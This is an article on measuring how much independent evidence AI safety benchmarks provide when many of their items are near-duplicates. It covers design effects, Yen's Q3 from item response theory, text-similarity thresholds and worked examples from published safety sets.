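# Measuring the True Coverage of AI Safety Evaluation Sets That Contain Near-Duplicate Items

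## What a safety score is made of and what repeated items do to it

A safety evaluation set is a collection of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Developers and auditors use it to estimate how often an AI model behaves safely, usually as a percentage. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before it deploys a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for oversight, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). But the prompts tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the next, so a set of 500 prompts can provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated tests would. An audit for repetition finds near-duplicate prompts, estimates how many independent tests they amount to, and determines how to handle the surplus.

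### Items, answers and the average

In the most familiar safety test, the model receives a harmful request, such as one for a convincing phishing email, and passes if it refuses. HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used sets, consist of requests like this. A model could pass all of them by refusing everything, so other sets, such as OR-Bench-Hard, contain harmless requests that look harmful ("How do I kill a Python process?"). The model passes these by answering.

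Reward models need a different test. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or select its output. The test presents one prompt with two answers, and the reward model passes if it gives the safer answer the higher score. RewardBench, which covers safety along with other qualities, works this way. The catalogue in *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists it as a table of 149 models by 2,985 comparisons.

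An item is a prompt with its scoring rule, or a comparison of two answers. The rule is part of the item because it can change the result. A common way to score AdvBench is to search the answer for set refusal phrases, while HarmBench uses a second language model as judge. An answer that apologises and then complies might pass a phrase search but fail with a judge.

A response matrix is a table of scored answers with one row per model and one column per item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected an unusually large one for safety, with 5,255 items from eight sets and up to 192 language models. A model's published score is the average of its row. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that the matrix contains far more information than these averages, because it also shows which models pass which items. For instance,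 if two columns agree for nearly every model, the items may be the same question, or both may be very easy.

Averaging a model's results across all prompts gives each prompt equal weight, and usually nobody has chosen that weighting on its merits. If a set has forty prompts about weapons and five about self-harm, weapons count eight times as much as self-harm in the score.

### Three meanings of coverage

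People who praise a set's coverage may mean any of three properties, and a set can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage may mean the range of harms, phrasings and situations that occur in the set at all. The first step of an audit, the search for near-duplicate items, measures this range by reducing the set to its distinct requests. It is harder to measure how those requests compare with what people really ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how close the two sets are to the real attacks their designers wanted to represent.

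The precision of a score depends on the number of independent observations. Twenty wordings of one request produce twenty answers but perhaps two or three independent pieces of evidence. The audit expresses this as an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision as the actual set. Drawing several answers to the same prompt improves precision only up to a point. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 held-out prompts and reported four prompts with a response more harmful than a reference refusal. That figure is based on 1,640 answers, but at most 328 independent prompts.

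Coverage can also mean the number of distinct behaviours that the set measures. A hundred unrelated harmful requests may be a hundred independent observations but all measure one thing, the model's readiness to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' scores on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, so running both makes the measurement more precise but adds little breadth. The step that measures breadth computes an effective dimensionality, a count of the separate directions in which models differ. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, got 1.7 for the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by capability.

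### Two errors, and why one correction does not fix both

Repeating a request gives it extra weight in the average and makes the margin of error look too small. A hypothetical set of 100 items shows these two effects separately. Eighty items are unrelated harmful requests, and the other 20 are rewordings of a single request for a phishing email. Models A and B refuse the same 60 unrelated requests. Model A also refuses all 20 rewordings of the phishing request, while model B complies with all of them.

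| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 100 items | 80% | 60% |
| Score if the phishing request counts once | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| 95% margin, treating all items as independent | ±7.8 points | ±9.6 points |
| 95% margin, allowing for the repeated request | ±10.9 points | ±24.9 points |

The models differ on one request out of 81, but their scores differ by 20 points. Counting each request once would give a gap of 1.2 points. The 20-point gap is an error only if the weights are unintended. An evaluator who believes that phishing makes up a fifth of the danger has weighted it correctly, but few sets come with an argument for their weights.

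The margin of error estimates how far the score might have moved if the set had contained a different sample of similar requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term benchmark accuracy for performance on the fixed set and generalized accuracy for performance on the wider population of similar questions. Item sampling matters only for generalized accuracy, which is nearly always the one people care about.

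The textbook standard error of a pass rate p on n items, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, assumes n separate draws, but the invented set contains only 81 separate draws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a correction from the social sciences. It multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score for every ordered pair of different items in the same group, sums these products, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the squared standard error. For model A, each phishing item scores 0.2 above the average and there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so the added term is 380 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.00152. Adding this to the original squared standard error of 0.0016 raises the standard error from 4.0 to 5.6 points. Model B's standard error rises more because its phishing items score 0.6 below its average.

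This arithmetic doesn't change the 80% or the 60%. An evaluator who corrects only the margin of error still reports an average that gives repeated items too much weight, and one who reweights the average but keeps n = 100 in the textbook formula still overstates its precision.

How much the naive standard error understates the uncertainty varies a lot across real datasets. Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, a reading test with far fewer questions per passage. In simulations, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found average ratios from about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on how many questions were in a group and how strongly they were correlated.

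The weighting error can bias the average, although it gets less attention and some evaluators doubt that it matters. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, argues that duplication does not shift an average in expectation and only makes the interval too narrow. This holds if the repeated requests are, on the whole, no easier or harder than the rest. But in the set of 200 harmful queries to which the argument applies, all the repetition is in one source, a collection of questions about laboratory protocols, where 66 queries form 28 groups. This source supplies 33% of the average, but would supply 17% if each group counted once. If models treat protocol questions differently from the other queries, the average will give too much weight to the protocol results, and widening the interval will not correct that.

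Sometimes the correction changes almost nothing. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of image generators with 10,709 culture-specific prompts derived from 1,452 underlying harms. It averaged the results within groups of related prompts and then tested the group averages, which corrects both weight and margin, and the measured gap fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Presumably no small family of prompts was driving the result, but establishing that required the check.

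### The two-parameter model

An average counts every pass alike, although some items are much easier than others. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that grew up in educational testing, explains each answer by a trait of the model tested and by properties of the item. The common two-parameter version is

P(pass) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ (theta) is the trait level, the model's estimated position on whatever the test measures, such as strictness in refusing. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, calls it "ability", even when the trait is a tendency rather than a skill. The difficulty b is the trait level at which half the answers pass, and the discrimination a is how sharply the pass rate changes around that point. Analysts estimate all three from the response matrix of a model panel, the group of models whose answers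 they collected.

An easy item, perhaps a blunt request that most models refuse, might have a = 1 and b = −1, and a hard one, perhaps a request with a plausible cover story, might have a = 2 and b = 1.

| Item | Pass probability at θ = 0 | Pass probability at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (a = 1, b = −1) | logistic(1) = 73% | logistic(2) = 88% |
| Hard (a = 2, b = 1) | logistic(−2) = 12% | logistic(0) = 50% |

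Between the two trait levels the pass rate rises by 15 points on the easy item and by 38 on the hard one, so the hard item does more to tell these two models apart. (Test information adds up this kind of contribution over a whole set, at each trait level.)

This theory justifies the plain average if all items discriminate equally. Truong and Koyejo prove that, in that case, the number of passes contains all the information about θ in the answers. Safety sets do not seem to meet this condition. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight sets, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. However, the simpler, equal-discrimination model did better on seven of the sets under a criterion that heavily penalizes extra parameters.

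### Local independence

In IRT, the probability of a complete row of answers, given θ, is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. This assumption is called local independence, and *AI Cartography* (2026) defines it in this form. It means that among models at the same trait level, passing one item should give an analyst no further information about passing another. Language models can violate this assumption even if they start afresh with each prompt and cannot remember the previous one, because two items can depend on some shared factor besides the trait, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains.

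The product rule fails for near-duplicate items. Suppose the hard item appears twice in slightly different words, and every model gives both versions the same answer. At θ = 1 the rule predicts two passes 25% of the time, two failures 25% of the time, and a split the other 50%, but the answers never split. This error also affects the estimate of θ. A single pass on the hard item favours θ = 1 over θ = 0 by 50 to 12, or about 4 to 1. When the copy is included, the formula squares that ratio to nearly 18 to 1, although the second answer added no evidence. Baghaei's *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* describes the same problem in tests of people, where dependence makes the data too predictable, spreads the estimates too far apart and makes the test look more reliable than it is.

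Educational testing ran into this problem first, with reading comprehension. Reading a passage takes time, so test-makers ask several questions about each one, but as Wainer, Bradlow and Wang explain in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* (2007), each additional question is harder to write without repeating what earlier ones tested. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests* (1991), Sireci, Thissen and Wainer showed that traditional methods substantially overestimated the reliability of two such tests. When the US military computerised its aptitude test, it removed the dependence between questions by asking only one per passage, and it cut the typical passage from about 300 words to 120 to reduce the reading needed for each question. However, scores on the new section correlated only 0.38 with scores on the old one, against a median of 0.72 for the other sections, and Wainer and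 colleagues conclude that the section now measured something else. They prefer to keep the passage and its questions together and score them as one unit, called a testlet.

It is not settled how often language-model tests break the assumption. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that on two well-known capability tests, ARC and HellaSwag, only about 1% of item pairs agreed noticeably more than the trait would explain, probably because the items shared templates or topics. However, a small share of pairs can involve a large share of the items. A set of 500 items has 124,750 pairs. Twenty groups of twelve near-duplicates would account for only 1,320 of those pairs, also about 1%, but would contain 240 of the 500 items.

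## Finding items that repeat each other in wording or in answers

Most near-duplicates in a safety set come from how the set is written. A developer who takes the template "Write a [message] that tricks [a person] into [an action]" and fills each of the three blanks from a list of ten options gets a thousand items from one idea. Questions about the same source text, as in a testlet, also tend to overlap. Some developers add variants on purpose, as in RM-Bench, where reward models score the same answer in several styles. Language models now write many test prompts too, and a model told to produce fifty variations of a seed prompt will return about fifty near-duplicates.

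New sets also borrow from old ones, so an evaluator who pools public sets may collect the same request twice. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, pooled prompts from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. It removed near-duplicates, then split the remaining prompts, roughly 43,000, into a working pool and a test set of 2,000. If it had split the prompts first, some test prompts would probably have had near-copies in the working pool.

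If a developer records the template, seed or source text of each item, auditors can read the groups of near-duplicates directly from that record. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct the groups from the items' wording, models' answers, or both.

### Comparing the wording

The simplest text comparison cuts each prompt into shingles, overlapping runs of a fixed number of characters, and counts how many shingles two prompts share. The Jaccard similarity of prompts A and B is

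J(A, B) = (shingles that occur in both) / (shingles that occur in at least one),

which runs from 0 to 1. *FUSE* uses shingles of eight characters, after putting the text in lower case and stripping whitespace. The table applies this recipe, with all spaces removed, to the harmless prompt "How do I kill a Python process?", which has 18 shingles.

| Compared with | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity |
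|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 13 of 24 | 0.54 |
| "How do I kill a python?" | 10 of 19 | 0.53 |
| "What is the command to terminate a Python script?" | 0 of 52 | 0 |

The reworded question and the question about a snake get almost the same similarity score. The paraphrase gets none, because the longest run of characters it shares with the original ("apython") is one character too short.

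Long prompts cause a different error by making unrelated requests look like near-duplicates. Suppose two attack prompts open with the same 400-character role-play story and end with unrelated 40-character requests. They share 393 of 473 shingles, a similarity of 0.83. An auditor who knows the story can cut it out before comparing the prompts.

Comparing every pair is quick for 500 items but slow for tens of thousands. *Chain of Risk* used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, a method that reduces each prompt to a short signature and compares only prompts whose signatures partly match. It built its shingles from tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, instead of characters.

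Sentence embeddings can find paraphrases. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Comparing prompts this way can match "kill a Python process" with "terminate a Python script". But texts on the same subject also tend to score high, so a harmful request and a harmless question about the same chemical may look like near-duplicates. Some safety sets include such pairs on purpose, to check whether a model can tell them apart.

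### Choosing a threshold

Neither measure has a natural cut-off. A cosine similarity of 0.85 may be rare with one embedding model and common with another, and prompts on a single subject are closer to each other than prompts on many subjects. An auditor therefore needs to score a comparison set with the same method to see how much similarity to expect without repetition. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that only about 11% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench had no near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Over 45% of AdvBench prompts still had a near-duplicate at 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99.

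The samples have to be the same size because an item in a set of 520 can match any of 519 others, while an item in a set of 100 can match only 99. Harmful requests also often open with the same few verbs, while mathematics problems come with different stories and numbers, so some of the gap may come from subject and style. A better comparison for a safety set would be harmful requests written independently by several people, though it would cost more to make.

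*FUSE* compared its 200 harm queries using character shingles. Of the 19,900 pairs, 155 had a similarity of at least 0.50. The check found 38 redundant queries at a threshold of 0.80, all from ProtocolQA, the collection of laboratory questions. The ProtocolQA queries formed 28 groups: one of twelve, one of nine, one of seven, one of four, four of three, two of two, and 18 single queries. The highest similarity between any two queries was 0.974, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing.

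The threshold made little difference here. The ten groups with more than one query contain 143 pairs. If all of these reached 0.50, only 12 other pairs in the whole set did, so a much lower threshold would have merged few more queries. Paraphrases are the larger uncertainty. *FUSE* reports only single queries from its other three sources, 134 in all, but a shingle count would not detect two that made the same request in different words. Removing the redundant queries leaves 162, which *FUSE* also uses as its effective sample size. This figure is thus better read as an upper limit on the number of distinct requests in the set, unless some of the matches are different questions about the same protocol.

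*FUSE* also compared the harm queries with its 298 scenarios for testing refusal under pressure, and no pair reached 0.50. It did not search for duplicates within those scenarios or within its bank of 3,773 knowledge questions.

### Chains of similar items

Once the pairs have scores, the auditor has to group the items. The common method links every pair that scores above the threshold, then groups all items that are connected, either directly or through other items. This can put two items that have nothing in common in the same group.

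Suppose each prompt in a series has 100 shingles, and each new prompt replaces ten of the first prompt's remaining shingles with new ones. Neighbours share 90 of 110 shingles, a similarity of 0.82. Prompts two steps apart share 80 of 120, or 0.67, and the first and the eleventh share none. With a threshold of 0.80, all eleven prompts still end up in one group because each is linked to the next.

A stricter rule, complete linkage, adds an item to a group only if it resembles every item already there. This prevents chains but may split a real family of rewordings if some of its members differ too much from each other. An auditor can run both rules and read the groups on which they disagree. Large groups are worth reading even where the rules agree, and in *FUSE* an auditor would start with the group of twelve.

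Filters that delete items as they go can have the same problem. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes through a benchmark in its original order and discards each item that is too similar to an earlier one. The paper says this always keeps the first item of a redundant pair, but its formula compares each item with all earlier items, including discarded ones. If B resembles A, and C resembles B but not A, the filter discards both B and C, and the set loses the request in C. Comparing each item only with those still in the set would prevent this loss, but the result would still depend on the order of the items, which is usually arbitrary.

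### Comparing the answers

Similar wording suggests that two items repeat each other but doesn't prove it. Near-duplicates distort a score because models answer them similarly, and an auditor with a matrix of each model's response to each item can check directly whether they do.

Wang and colleagues look for repeated items by correlating the results of two items across models, and they discard an item if either this correlation or the text similarity is too high. But the results of good items correlate even if the items are unrelated. Suppose half the models in a panel have θ = −2 and half have θ = 2, and two unrelated items each have discrimination 2 and difficulty 0. The weaker models pass each item about 2% of the time and the stronger ones about 98%, so the results correlate at 0.93. A filter on plain correlation would then discard one of the items because both separate the two halves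 of the panel well.

Yen's Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, takes out the effect of the trait first. The analyst fits an IRT model to the response matrix and estimates the trait level of each model. For model i and item j, the residual is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the pass probability that the IRT model predicts:

d_ij = x_ij − P_j(θ_i).

Q3 for items j and k is the correlation between d_ij and d_ik across all models in the panel.

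For example, the hard item from the previous section has a pass probability of 12% at θ = 0 and 50% at θ = 1, so a model at θ = 0 that passes has a residual of 0.88, and a model at θ = 1 that fails has a residual of −0.50. If the set contains a second version of the item and every model gives both versions the same answer, the two columns of residuals are identical and Q3 is 1. If the second item is unrelated, a surprising pass on one item doesn't help predict the residual on the other, and Q3 should be close to 0.

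It should in fact be slightly below 0 because the trait estimates come from the same answers as the residuals, so a model's negative residuals roughly balance its positive ones. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation for the expected value under local independence, −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. That is −0.11 for a test of ten items and −0.002 for a set of 500, which is small enough to ignore.

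### When Q3 is high enough to matter

Psychometricians have used various fixed cut-offs for Q3. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) argues that no single value suits every test, but in its simulations a cut-off of about 0.2 above the average Q3 was reasonably stable. Many analysts therefore subtract the average from each value to get adjusted Q3. The simulations used the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, and this does not seem to be true of safety items.

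*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* is the largest application of item response theory (IRT) to language models. It fitted IRT models to five capability benchmarks, using results from between 3,467 and 4,680 language models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
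| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* takes the near-zero mean Q3 values as a sign that local independence holds reasonably well at the level of the whole benchmark, but the mean is weak evidence. Suppose a set of 520 items consists of 52 groups of ten near-duplicates. Each group has 45 pairs, so 2,340 of the 134,940 pairs, or 1.7%, lie within a group. If Q3 were 0.5 for all of these and 0 for the rest, the mean would be 0.009, lower than the figures for TruthfulQA and ARC, even though the set would contain only 52 different requests.

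Real tests show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* describes a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer. The questionnaire's mean Q3 was −0.016, but its most dependent pair of items had an adjusted Q3 of 0.703.

The share of pairs above a cut-off is more useful, especially when expressed as the number of partners per item. On ARC, 1.1% of pairs would mean an average of nine partners above 0.20 for each item, if the check covered all 839 items together. However, the analysts split each benchmark into subsets of a little over a hundred items and fitted the IRT model to each subset separately. If the residuals also came from these separate fits, each item has about one partner on average, and near-duplicates in different subsets were never compared. HellaSwag was split into 50 subsets, so a random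 pair had only about a 2% chance of being in the same one.

Software such as the R function *yens_q3* can also report the largest Q3 in the set, with or without subtracting the mean. This will catch a single bad pair that barely affects the mean. But the largest of 134,940 correlations will be high by chance alone, and how high depends on the items and the panel, so the analyst needs to know how large it would be if the items were independent.

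### Simulated thresholds

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, get their thresholds by simulation. They work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to mark an answer, and test whether two criteria on the same list repeat each other. They treat the criteria as items and 48 answers by one language model to the same prompt as respondents.

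To compare two criteria, their version of Q3 estimates the quality of each answer from only the other criteria, then computes the two residuals. In ordinary Q3, a pair of near-duplicates pulls the quality estimate towards its own results, which makes its residuals smaller. This bias matters most when the list of criteria is short. In a safety set with groups of ten near-duplicates, leaving out two items would still leave eight from the same group in the estimate, so an auditor who already suspects a group should leave out all of it.

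Two sources of bias remain. The parameters come from the same 48 answers, and the quality estimates contain error. Yazdani and colleagues therefore simulate ten response matrices from the fitted model, in which the criteria are independent by construction, and run the whole procedure on each, including a new fit. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the absolute Q3 values from these simulations. If the criteria are independent, about 5% of pairs will exceed it.

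They also sorted the pairs by text similarity, using a cosine measure that gives less weight to common words. The table shows the share of pairs with a positive Q3 beyond the threshold, with the share in the artificial data in brackets.

| Dataset | Pairs with the least similar texts | Pairs with the most similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3.9% (4.2%) | 23.5% (11.6%) |
| Science | 4.2% (3.6%) | 20.2% (12.2%) |
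| RaR Science | 3.1% (2.7%) | 13.7% (10.3%) |
| RubricBench | 3.4% (4.1%) | 16.4% (10.7%) |

Pairs of criteria with dissimilar texts crossed the threshold about as often as independent pairs would, while pairs with similar texts crossed it 1.3 to 2 times as often. Wording therefore predicts shared residuals, but not well, since at least three quarters of the most similar pairs stayed under the threshold in every dataset. Some of these pairs may be real repeats that the test missed because it had only 48 answers.

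The figures in brackets are important because even in the artificial data, 10 to 12% of the pairs with similar texts crossed the threshold. Anyone who expected 5% would have greatly overestimated the repetition. The averages would again have been misleading, but in the other direction, because mean Q3 was lower than in the artificial data for all four datasets even though more of the pairs with similar texts crossed the threshold.

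### Small panels and related models

Few safety evaluators have thousands of models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five harm benchmarks on 13 open models, some of them fine-tuned or "abliterated" (edited to suppress refusals). Q3 is noisy with so few models. For two unrelated items and N independent models, chance gives the correlation a standard deviation of about 1/√N, which is 0.28 for 13 models and 0.18 for 30.

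In the set with 52 groups of ten, 132,600 pairs consist of items from different groups. With 30 models, about 14% of these pairs would have a Q3 above 0.20 by chance, which gives more than 18,000 false alarms, compared with at most 2,340 real pairs. With 192 models, the largest panel that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the standard deviation of Q3 due to chance falls to 0.07 and the number of false alarms falls to a few hundred. With 3,000 models, the standard deviation is under 0.02, and chance alone would almost never produce a Q3 of 0.20.

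A small panel of models can still help confirm groups that the text search has suggested. An auditor who tests only the 2,340 suspected pairs, or the average Q3 within each suspected group, has far fewer chances of a false alarm. Searching all pairs without first narrowing them by text requires hundreds of models.

All these figures assume that the models are independent respondents, but many are not. Public leaderboards contain many models that different people have fine-tuned from the same few base models. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 leaderboard models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning items. Two of the models are variants of Mistral 7B whose names differ only in the last training method, and their totals differ by 17 correct answers. They are not copies of each other, however, because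 on a task about humorous misspellings of names, one beats the other by about 30 percentage points when the correct option is A but trails it by about 35 points when the correct option is C.

If 30 models consist of six families of five, and the members of a family always answer alike, the panel effectively has six respondents, and chance alone gives Q3 a standard deviation above 0.4. Real families fall between this and full independence, so a quirk of one popular base model can make two unrelated items look dependent. The usual simulated thresholds do not correct for this, because the simulation draws every model's answers independently. An auditor can repeat the analysis with one model from each family to see which pairs still look dependent, or resample whole families to measure how much Q3 varies.

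### Two kinds of dependence

A high Q3, even in a large and varied panel, does not explain why two items go together. *A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) describes two kinds of dependence that Chen and Thissen distinguished in 1997. Surface dependence arises when items are so alike in content or position that the answer to one largely determines the answer to the other. The standard example is slightly different phrasings of one question. In the extreme case, the trait has no influence on the second answer. Underlying dependence arises when a group of items draws on another trait that the IRT model leaves out.

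Twenty harmful requests inside fictional stories could show underlying dependence even if the requests are otherwise unrelated. Some models are easier to mislead with fiction than their general strictness would suggest, and these models will fail more of the twenty than the IRT model predicts. Because the items are not repeats, deleting nineteen would discard information about nineteen kinds of harm.

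Q3 responds to both kinds of dependence. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which treats university courses as items and students as respondents, computed Q3 for simulated results with one trait and with two. All its methods flagged more pairs of courses when there were two traits. Simple centring of grades, which has no term for the second trait, flagged the most, an average of 124 of the 190 pairs. Even a multidimensional IRT model flagged 46. Kang and colleagues say that the available indices measure overall violations of local independence and do not single out surface dependence, and that indices which compare items in pairs become unreliable with few respondents.

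### Four combinations of wording and answers

Text similarity and Q3 fail in different ways, so an auditor learns most from using them together.

| Wording | Answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Versions of one request | Put the items in one group |
| Similar | Different | A small change that matters to models, or noise | Keep the items apart if the difference holds up with more answers |
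| Different | Similar | A paraphrase, an extra trait, or an effect of scoring | Read the items before grouping them |
| Different | Different | Separate requests | Count them as separate |

"Similar answers" here means a high Q3, and not just that most models pass both items.

Items that match in both respects may still ask about different things. In the breast cancer questionnaire, the pair with an adjusted Q3 of 0.703 asked about numbness at rest and numbness during activity. The developers judged the two questions to be clinically distinct and kept both. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* used the rule of 0.2 above the average to remove items, and kept the member of each pair that fitted the Rasch model better. Either choice can be reasonable, but if both items are kept, their answers are still not independent, and the margin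 of error has to allow for that.

Items with similar wording often have different answers when one word changes the task. The 250 Navigation items in BIG-Bench Hard all ask whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places two items close together if the same language models do unusually well on both. The Navigation items fell into two separate clusters, 145 with the correct answer "No" and 105 with "Yes". A text search would probably put all 250 in one group. The same can happen in a safety set with a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one, where a model passes by refusing the first and answering the second.

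Translations of the same question can differ in difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions from the mathematics test MGSM and the general knowledge test MMLU in several languages. The rank correlation of difficulty between languages averaged only about 0.5, although item parameters estimated from two halves of the model pool agreed strongly within each language. A multilingual embedding model would mark these translations as near-duplicates, and an auditor who merged them would lose real differences in difficulty.

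Random variation can also make true repeats look different. If each model refuses a request half the time, whatever the wording, single answers to two wordings will agree only by chance, and Q3 will be near 0. Sampling several answers to each prompt and correlating the averages is a fairer test.

Pairs of items with different wording but similar answers need the most reading. If both items make the same request, the text search missed a paraphrase and they belong in one group. If they share a device such as a fictional frame, the auditor should keep them as distinct items and record the device for the analysis of how many behaviours the set measures. The scoring rule may also cause the similarity. In the data of Luo and colleagues, items with the same correct answer often lay close together even if they had little else in common. In a separate run of 18 models on 2,399 items, this pattern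 was stronger when the scoring compared option labels such as A and B than when it compared the text of the options. A safety scorer that searches for refusal phrases could likewise make unrelated items look dependent. Rescoring a sample with a judge model would show whether this has happened.

Where both wording and answers differ, the auditor can count the items as separate. But Q3 needs results that vary between models, and results on an item that every model passes hardly vary. Yazdani and colleagues include a pair of criteria only if the results on both vary. In their training data, between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the model, had the same verdict for every answer in a group. Safety sets that nearly all current models pass have the same problem. For their easiest items, the auditor must either rely on the wording alone or add weaker models to the panel, including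 some without safety training, until the answers differ.

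## Counting how many independent items the set is worth

Sorting items into groups shows which ones repeat each other, but not how much evidence each repeat adds. Twelve rewordings of a request count as twelve items if a model's answer to one doesn't help predict its answers to the others, and as one item if the model always answers them alike. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965.

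### The design effect

Suppose one model answers n items, divided into groups of m, and scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Two scores from the same group have correlation r, the intraclass correlation, and scores from different groups are uncorrelated.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances of σ². Each item has m − 1 partners in its group, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of rσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average score:

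variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The part before the bracket is the variance for n independent items. The bracket is the design effect, and the effective sample size is n divided by it. If r is 0.1, a set of 500 items in groups of ten has a design effect of 1.9 and is worth about 263 independent items. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the set is worth about 91.

Adding more wordings of the same item soon stops helping. On its own, a group of m wordings is worth m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent items, which approaches 1/r as m grows. With r = 0.5, two wordings are worth 1.33 items, ten are worth 1.82, and a million are worth just under 2. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives this ceiling for repeated attempts at one problem and shows that about 1/r attempts get halfway to it. A set built from k templates of equal size is therefore worth at most k/r items, however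 many wordings each template produces.

Unequal groups change only the count of pairs. A group of size m contains m² − m ordered pairs, so the whole set contains S − n, where S is the sum of the squared group sizes. The design effect becomes

1 + r(S/n − 1).

The ratio S/n is the average size of the group that a randomly chosen item belongs to. Large groups raise it a lot because they contain many items, each with many partners. A common shortcut, which Kaur uses and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* calls a reasonable approximation, puts the plain average group size into the first formula instead of S/n. This works when the groups are similar in size, but it badly understates the design effect when a few groups are much larger than the rest.

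Bay and Yearick show that the variance formula still holds when the correlation differs between pairs, as long as r is the mean correlation over all pairs and the scores share one pass rate.

### The FUSE queries

The ten groups of protocol questions in *FUSE* range from two queries to twelve, and the other 152 of its 200 harm queries are single, so

S = 12² + 9² + 7² + 4² + (4 × 3²) + (2 × 2²) + 152 = 486,

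and S/n is 2.43. The effective sample sizes below do not come from *FUSE*. They are a new calculation from its published group sizes, and they assume the same variance for every query.

| Intraclass correlation r | Design effect of the plain average | Plain average is worth | Average of group averages is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 items | 169 items |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 175 items | 169 items |
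| 0.5 | 1.72 | 117 items | 166 items |
| 1 | 2.43 | 82 items | 162 items |

*FUSE* counts 162 effective queries and concludes that an interval which treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That is correct for r = 1 if the evaluator first averages each group to a single value and then averages the 162 values. But the scores in *FUSE* are plain averages over responses. If all the answers in the group of twelve go the same way, they move a plain average twelve times as far as a single query does. The factor for r = 1 is then √2.43, or 1.56. (The shortcut with the average group size also gives 162, because 200 queries in 162 groups average 1.23 per group.)

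For the plain average, 162 would be about right if r were 0.16. But r can't be calculated from group sizes alone, and it would be hard to estimate in this set because 123 of the 143 pairs within groups are in the three largest groups. The estimate would depend almost entirely on a model's results on three families of protocol questions.

### Estimating the correlation from one model's answers

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups. An auditor estimates it by comparing the variation in pass rates between groups with the variation in scores within each group.

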